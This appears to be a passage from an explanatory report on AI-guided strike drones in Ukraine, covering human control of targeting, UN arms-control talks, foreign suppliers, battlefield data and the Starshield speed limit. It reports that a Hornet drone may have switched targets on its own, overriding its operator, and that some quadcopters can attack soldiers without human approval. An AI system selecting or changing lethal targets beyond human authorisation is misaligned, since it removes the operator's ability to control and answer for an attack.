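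The pamphlet's plan was for over 6,000 Hornets a month, and reported use is a little over half of that. The reported figure is good evidence of scale but doesn't show what share hit, and there seems to be no public hit rate for the Hornet. Shumlianskyi mentions misses in which the automatic lock failed to account for small obstacles or the drone could not turn sharply enough. The source names the armed forces as the user, not the USF.

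Perennial also makes Merops, an interceptor for use against Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, credited it with hit rates as high as 95%, according to DroneXL. That figure is for the best results, so the average is presumably lower.

### Who chooses the target?

On a Shrike, the pilot chooses the target. "A human designates every target", Meier writes, and the software automates what follows. He says this is a choice and not a technical limitation. According to InternetUA's *Компанії SkyFall та Auterion домовилися про спільне виробництво дронів у Німеччині* (2026), he said in November that the delivered Shrikes had target detection as well as terminal guidance. If so, the software may also be suggesting targets to the pilot.

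The Bumblebee already works that way. Its software identifies possible targets, "which the human operator then chooses from", the source close to Perennial told Janes. The source said the company deliberately built the drone not to be fully autonomous, and that it does not support fully autonomous target selection or engagement.

Accounts of the Hornet are harder to reconcile. A Janes reference work describes its optical system as designed for the "autonomous detection, tracking, and engagement of targets", and the defence source said that most Hornet strikes used AI guidance and targeting. But Shumlianskyi writes that the operator sees prompts on the screen and decides independently which target to attack. The reference work and Shumlianskyi could both be right if the first describes what the system can do and the second describes how crews use it. Investigators can identify a drone's cameras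 and radios from wreckage much more easily than they can tell whether anyone approved its last target.

Shumlianskyi's article says that in some cases a Hornet changed its target and attacked infantry, and he suggests that mobile fire teams may be on a list of priority targets. If the software made the switch, it overrode the operator's choice. But the operator could also have redirected the drone, since it can carry a radio or a Starlink terminal. The article doesn't establish which happened.

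A source in Russia's security services told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones striking Russia flew autonomously along pre-programmed routes. This doesn't show that the drones selected their own targets, because a drone can follow such a route to a refinery that a planner chose the day before.

In July 2025 a journalist asked Helsing's Simon Brünjes whether the company's HX-2 drone could find and strike a target alone after losing contact with its operator. "Technically yes", he replied, but Helsing was not giving Ukrainian forces this function "at the moment", according to Odessa Journal. He spoke of a "delicate moral boundary" and said the company wanted the system to remain under human control. If an HX-2 loses contact before anyone has approved a target, it is supposed to return to where it last had a signal so the operator can reassess.

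Auterion and Helsing keep a person in the decision as a matter of policy. Those policies could change, and the phrase "at the moment" allows for this. A software update can also change a drone's behaviour without changing its appearance, and Auterion plans to add swarming to the Shrikes through such an update. Outsiders therefore have little ability to check that the limits still apply.

Some Ukrainian developers have gone further. According to DroneXL's summary, X-Drone, which has delivered more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons, has developed quadcopters that can attack soldiers with or without a person's approval. Chivers could not establish whether anyone was using them without that approval. A foreign company's refusal to supply this function may therefore have little effect on whether Ukraine gets it.

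### Objections, replies and the UN talks

The main legal objection concerns the duty to distinguish soldiers from civilians. Soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded are also protected, and software that recognises the shape of a person or a lorry may not be able to tell whether it is a lawful target. Commanders must also weigh expected harm to civilians against the military advantage of an attack, which depends on circumstances that a camera cannot show. If a drone selects the wrong target, it may be hard to hold anyone responsible. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest.

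These objections apply much more strongly to a drone that selects its own target than to one that only completes an approved attack. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell either, and a person has at least looked at the guided drone's target. The particular risk of terminal guidance is that the software loses its target and locks onto something else, or that a civilian comes close after the link has failed and nobody can abort. OECD's *Germany Funds AI-Enabled Strike Drones for Ukraine* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI harms, lists the Shrike order as an incident or hazard. The entry is a poor guide to expert opinion because an AI system generated the text and the OECD does not present it as its official view.

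A person's approval may be a weak check on the drone. According to Shumlianskyi, the Hornet's cameras can acquire a target from about 300 to 500 m away. At its cruising speed of 100 to 120 km/h, the drone covers that distance in 9 to 18 seconds. Unless the operator sends it round again, they have only that long to decide whether a highlighted vehicle is military, perhaps from a poor picture. People under time pressure tend to accept a computer's suggestion.

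Swarms would leave even less time for each decision. In a live-fire test in Florida in January 2026, one operator assigned objectives to three drones and authorised their strikes on three targets, according to Janes, citing Auterion. That seems manageable, but with 30 drones, a ten-second look at each target would take five minutes, and the operator would be under pressure to approve targets in groups.

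The companies reply that a person does decide, and that automation after the decision makes attacks more reliable under jamming. Schmidt has also defended human control, warning in a 2024 talk at Stanford of a "Dr. Strangelove situation" in which a weapon makes the decision on its own. He also argued that AI weapons could make land invasions practically impossible, which is a reason to build them but leaves open how much they should decide. Some developers are less comfortable, including Nazar Bigun, who said, "I think we created the monster." His Ukrainian company, NORDA Dynamics, has supplied more than 50,000 terminal guidance modules.

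Ukraine has called for international rules while expanding its use of these drones. Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that global rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. He also blamed the arms race on Russia's invasion. Ukraine is short of soldiers and faces heavy jamming, so giving up guidance that Russia is also developing would put it at an immediate military disadvantage.

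The main UN talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts had until 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement and was due to report to the treaty's review conference that November. A 2025 draft described an autonomous weapon as one that can identify or select a target and attack it without human intervention in those tasks. That description probably excludes a Shrike whose pilot has marked the target, but it might include a Hornet, depending on whether "can" refers to what the drone is technically able to do or how its crew has set it up.

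The group works by consensus, so a single state can block a text. In November 2025, more than 150 states backed a resolution urging it to finish the draft with a view to negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against. Even if the group had agreed on a report, states would still have had to negotiate binding rules. Germany and Ukraine have both joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which already obliges them to check whether new weapons are lawful, though they do not have to publish the results.

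## What do foreign companies and Ukraine each gain and risk?

Foreign drone companies gain test results in Ukraine that they could not get on a training range, and a selling point with other armies. Ukraine gains weapons, often paid for by donors, and some influence over how they develop. But Ukrainian crews suffer the consequences when a product fails, and Ukraine's forces can come to depend on a service that someone abroad can restrict. In October 2026, for example, a speed limit on SpaceX's military satellite service disrupted Ukrainian drone missions.

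### How combat testing works

Brave1's Test in Ukraine programme lets a foreign company test its product against real Russian jamming and gives it access to pilots with combat experience. The company mostly gets back a list of faults, which is very useful early in development. Jamming methods at the front change quickly, so a company that tests only at home may spend a year solving a problem that no longer matters.

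To act on fault reports, some companies keep engineers in close contact with crews. Typically, a crew sends flight logs and video after a failed mission, an engineer looks for the cause, and the crew tries again with new software or a replacement part. Helsing's support chat with the 59th Assault Brigade is one example.

When Ukraine tests foreign drones, it risks its crews' time and safety as well as the price of the drones. A crew that spends an afternoon on a drone that won't start can't carry out attacks during that time, and it may be within reach of Russian drones throughout. The companies risk exposing their designs to Russian specialists, who collect wreckage and have already examined Perennial Autonomy's Hornet and Bumblebee.

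Outsiders rarely see combat results, since neither the manufacturer nor the unit has much reason to publish a poor hit rate. "Combat-proven" can mean anything from ten trial flights to thousands of missions.

### Who controls the battlefield data?

Ukraine can also offer battlefield images to companies that never send it a drone. Developers train target acquisition software on large collections of labelled images, and the useful collections show vehicles as they look in war: under netting, half hidden by trees, or on a poor video feed. Few armies outside Ukraine and Russia have many recent images of that kind.

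The best-known partner is Palantir, an American company that makes data-analysis software for armies and intelligence agencies. According to The Insider's *General AI* (2026), Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, visited Kyiv in June 2022, and a small local team adapts the software to front-line needs. The software combines data from satellites, drones and other sources so that commanders don't have to search dozens of separate systems. The Insider names the Ukrainian military as the user, not the Unmanned Systems Forces (USF).

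After meeting Karp in May 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called the cooperation "win-win". He said partners could "train their AI models on real data from a modern war", while Ukraine would get faster development of autonomous systems and new technology for the front. He did not mention payment or a share of later sales.

Ukraine has tried to keep control of the data. In January 2026 Brave1 announced a "Dataroom", built with Palantir, where approved developers train and test models in a secure environment. The defence ministry has said partners can train models without direct access to its sensitive databases.

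These safeguards protect the images better than their value, because a company that leaves with a trained model takes much of what made the data worth having, even though Ukraine still has the data. Whether the company may sell the model to another army depends on contract terms that Ukraine does not seem to have published. Guarding the data with an American company's software also adds another supplier that Ukraine would struggle to replace.

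### Three drones that struggled

Like Helsing, the American company Anduril has supplied drones that disappointed. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Ukraine's security service, the SBU, had stopped using Anduril's Altius strike drone in 2024 because the drones crashed and missed their targets. Anduril replied that it develops weapons by testing constantly and failing often, which is reasonable on a test range, but the SBU's crews needed reliable drones.

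The German start-up Stark had trouble before its drone reached that stage. In autumn 2025 the Financial Times reported that its Virtus strike drone had missed on all four attempts in trials with British and German forces. Stark replied, much as Anduril had, that it had crashed many drones and that this was how it developed them. Four attempts are a small sample, but a drone that normally hits 80% of the time would miss all four only about once in 600 sets of four attempts.

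Shield AI's V-BAT, an American reconnaissance drone that takes off vertically, is a more encouraging case because, by the manufacturer's account, Ukraine kept using it. Shield AI says the drone passed Ukrainian jamming tests in 2024, after work on flying without satellite navigation, and that Ukrainian forces have since used it to find air-defence systems for artillery to hit.

### Did buyers rely on combat results?

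Perennial Autonomy has the clearest record of sales following use in Ukraine. In May 2026 a Pentagon counter-drone task force awarded it a three-year contract for Merops interceptors, Bumblebees and Hornets, according to *Pentagon Backs AI Counter-Drone Startup with $500 Million Deal* (Magill, 2026). The contract is worth up to $500 million, but the Pentagon may order much less.

The Army's earlier purchase of Merops interceptors is firmer evidence of demand. In April the Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, told Congress that the Army had bought 13,000 of them and begun sending them to the Middle East. At about $15,000 each, the price Magill gives, they would cost roughly $195 million. The Army was facing Iranian Shaheds, and Merops had already been used against Shaheds in Ukraine, so combat results probably influenced the decision a good deal.

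The Americans also ran their own tests. In February the task force signed a $5.2 million contract to evaluate a newer Bumblebee, and the Army flew Hornets in exercises in Lithuania and Poland. By May American forces in the Middle East were using all three products, so the Pentagon no longer had to rely on Ukraine's account of how they performed.

If American demand outgrows Perennial's production, the company may come under pressure to supply its own government before Ukraine. There is no sign so far that deliveries to Ukraine have fallen.

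Germany relied much more on its own trials than on results from Ukraine. The HX-2 had done well at Munster in October 2025, and German lawmakers voted on strike drone orders on 25 February 2026, a month after the reports of failed launches in Ukraine. The German press put the first orders from Helsing and Stark at roughly €540 million in total. If Ukrainian results had been decisive, the reports of failed launches would have been a reason to wait. But trial results can't fully explain the orders, given how poorly Virtus had performed. Germany probably wanted two competing suppliers and expected both drones to improve.

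The live-fire tests took place in the week of 9 November 2026, after the funding. According to Höller, they covered the final approach and the warhead's effect, and the procurement office announced that the HX-2 and Virtus had both passed but did not say how many shots it fired or how many hit. Neither drone has finished qualification, although the army plans to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027.

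Private investors committed money even earlier. A funding round in June 2025 valued Helsing at €12 billion, before the HX-2 had completed its checks in Ukraine. Auterion's round that September reportedly valued it at more than $600 million, before most of its 33,000 kits for Ukraine had arrived. Neither valuation is current, but the timing suggests that investors were counting on European rearmament more than on hit rates. Companies with Ukrainian origins can attract this kind of money too. In November 2026 Williams and Hlad (2026), in *Defense Business Brief*, put the value of one drone maker founded in Ukraine at $6 billion.

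### The Starshield speed limit

Many of Ukraine's mid-range drones rely on a small Starlink terminal, which works far beyond the range of an ordinary radio and is hard to jam. Ukraine's military uses Starshield, SpaceX's military version of the service. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) cites a Radio Free Europe journalist whose sources say that the current Starshield contract runs until April 2027 and that Germany pays for it.

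SpaceX first used a speed limit on Starlink terminals to help Ukraine. In February 2026, it began shutting down terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h so that Russia could not attach them to attack drones (Carnegie Politika, 2026). Ukrainian forces used special accounts that were exempt from the limit. On 14 October, military accounts also began to lose their connections without warning.

Operators noticed the first Starlink failures at 1:43 a.m., according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Drones Were Hit by a 10-Day Starlink Speed Limit*. The state outlet says terminals had previously stayed connected at close to 470 km/h, and that the limit was 60 km/h at first and rose to 161 km/h (100 mph) that evening. Accounts from that day differ. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Ukraine says SpaceX limits Starlink operations, disrupting military* (2026), Serhii Beskrestnov, an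 adviser to Zelensky, had already put the limit at 160 km/h that morning, while the 7th Rapid Reaction Corps saw links drop for 10 to 20 seconds at 110 to 120 km/h. UNITED24 Media's explanation is that terminals took two or three minutes to disconnect after passing the limit, so crews blamed whatever speed they had reached by then.

The corps had to cancel some missions. Mid-range drones were affected most because they need to gain speed at launch, and an unstable link could prevent the launch, according to NV's *What SpaceX speed curbs mean for Ukrainian middle strikes* (2026). FPV pilots told NV that their drones did not use satellites and flew as before. An officer of the National Guard's Azov brigade noticed only a slight slowdown. In the USF, a battalion of the 59th Brigade told Militarnyi that the situation was complex but under control. UNITED24 Media reports a significant drop in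 successful strikes that day but gives no number.

The first day was likely the worst for the Hornet, which cruises faster than the initial limit of 60 km/h but slower than the later limit of 160 km/h. The higher limit was still a serious problem for interceptors, which have to catch Russia's newer jet-powered Shaheds.

Nobody has accepted responsibility for the limit on Starshield. Two American officials and a Western official told Reuters that the order came from inside the White House and reached the Pentagon's leaders as a message that the service needed to be slowed, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026). They did not name who made the decision. A senior American official replied that the president had never made such a request, which leaves open whether someone else in the White House did.

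Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, gave two explanations. On 15 October he said that the US government owned and controlled Starshield, so any limit was up to the military or the president. On 24 October he still maintained that the government controlled Starshield, but said that SpaceX itself had acted because Ukraine had broken the terms of the civilian Starlink service by using it for offensive strikes. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, quotes him as writing, "That loophole was closed last week."

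Both statements could be true if each service had its own limit. But Ukrainian officials were complaining about Starshield, the military service, and a breach of the civilian terms doesn't explain why that service failed. Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth denied any government role in the restriction, while Vice President JD Vance hinted at coordination with Musk, according to *Musk says he was behind Starlink speed restriction*, an Associated Press report published by KSL. Nine senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate.

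The suspected motive was Ukraine's campaign against Russian oil refineries, which Washington wanted stopped. The limit could not have prevented those strikes, because Starlink does not work in Russia and the drones that hit refineries use other links. If the limit was deliberate, it makes more sense as pressure on Ukraine to end the campaign. Kirill Lyukov, who heads the drone department of a large Ukrainian military charity, told Militarnyi that he suspected political pressure but could not rule out a software fault.

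Normal speeds returned on 24 October. Zelensky confirmed this, as did the new defence minister, Yevhenii Khmara, in RFE/RL's *Starlink Speed Restored, Says Ukrainian Defense Minister*. By 12 November Ukraine was reporting new limits, according to Euronews' *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026). SpaceX told Kyiv that there was a technical issue and no restrictions, but Zelensky said he did not believe this. Two soldiers said on 16 November that the 100 mph cap was in place, according to *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026).

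The timing was bad for air defence because Ukraine's prime minister expected Russia to launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, twelve times as many as in August. Zelensky said that interceptors lost their connection above 100 mph, so Shaheds were reaching electrical substations. He had an interest in emphasising the problem, but the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, also expected much more strain on Ukraine's other air defences.

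### The search for alternatives

After SpaceX cut off Russian users early in the year, CEPA's *Musk Throttles Russia's Battlefield Communications* called the cutoff a warning for Ukraine and Europe as well, noting that Musk had previously restricted Ukrainian connections near occupied Crimea.

Europe had no ready substitute for Starlink. Experts told Reuters that OneWeb, an existing European-owned network, was unsuited to front-line use and would need different terminals, according to *Can Europe step in as Ukraine struggles with Starlink* (The Straits Times, 2026). The EU's planned network, IRIS², is years away. *Telesat Lightspeed could give Ukraine a Starlink backup* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) discusses a Canadian network with a CA$2.3 billion contract, but that network is not yet in service either. *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own* (Tucker and Lawrence,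 2026) reported on 1 December that militaries were still scrambling for alternatives.

A drone can also operate without satellites, as the HX-2 does with its own radio link. Better guidance software would help any drone keep working if it loses its connection.

Paying for the service gives European governments some leverage. Oleh Katkov, a Ukrainian defence expert, told NV that European states had bought many of the military's Starlink subscriptions, and that SpaceX would listen to Germany or Britain more closely than to Kyiv. This leverage may have helped in October, but it did not prevent the limit or stop the trouble from returning in November.

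### Foreign systems or Ukrainian makers?

Fedorov argues that foreign partners bring engineers, capital and AI expertise, which help Ukraine get better weapons sooner. Some USF soldiers agree, at least about particular products. Oleksandr Karpyuk of the 59th Brigade, for example, wanted to keep working with the HX-2 even after its bad start. Donors have their own reasons to favour foreign partners, because an order for a German drone supports German factories and gives the German army a supplier.

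Zelensky has argued for funding Ukrainian manufacturers. In June 2025 he said that Ukraine's defence industry could produce more than $35 billion of weapons that year, but that about 40% of this capacity lacked funding. If factories are idle, a donor can get drones to the front without waiting for a new production line abroad. Basic Ukrainian models are also cheaper, though they may need more attempts per hit. Denmark has paid Ukrainian manufacturers directly since 2024.

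The Starshield episode is weaker evidence for Ukrainian control than it first appears. A Ukrainian-built drone that relies on Starlink is as exposed to an American decision as a Hornet, and the German HX-2 was not exposed to the Starshield decision. Ukrainian makers also buy many motors, batteries and other parts from China. The manufacturer's nationality matters less than whether anyone abroad can switch off the link, withhold a software update or stop a shipment of parts.

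Musk's own words are a strong argument for reducing the dependence. "Were Starlink to be turned off, the Ukrainian front line would collapse immediately," he wrote on 24 October, adding that this was not a threat. He has an interest in presenting his service as indispensable, and some units kept working through the October limit, which suggests that he exaggerates. But Axe (2026), in *Europe*, drew an urgent message for Europeans from the episode, and they have little time, because the Starshield contract reportedly ends in April 2027. IRIS² will not be ready by then, so Germany will probably have to keep paying SpaceX while it looks for an alternative.
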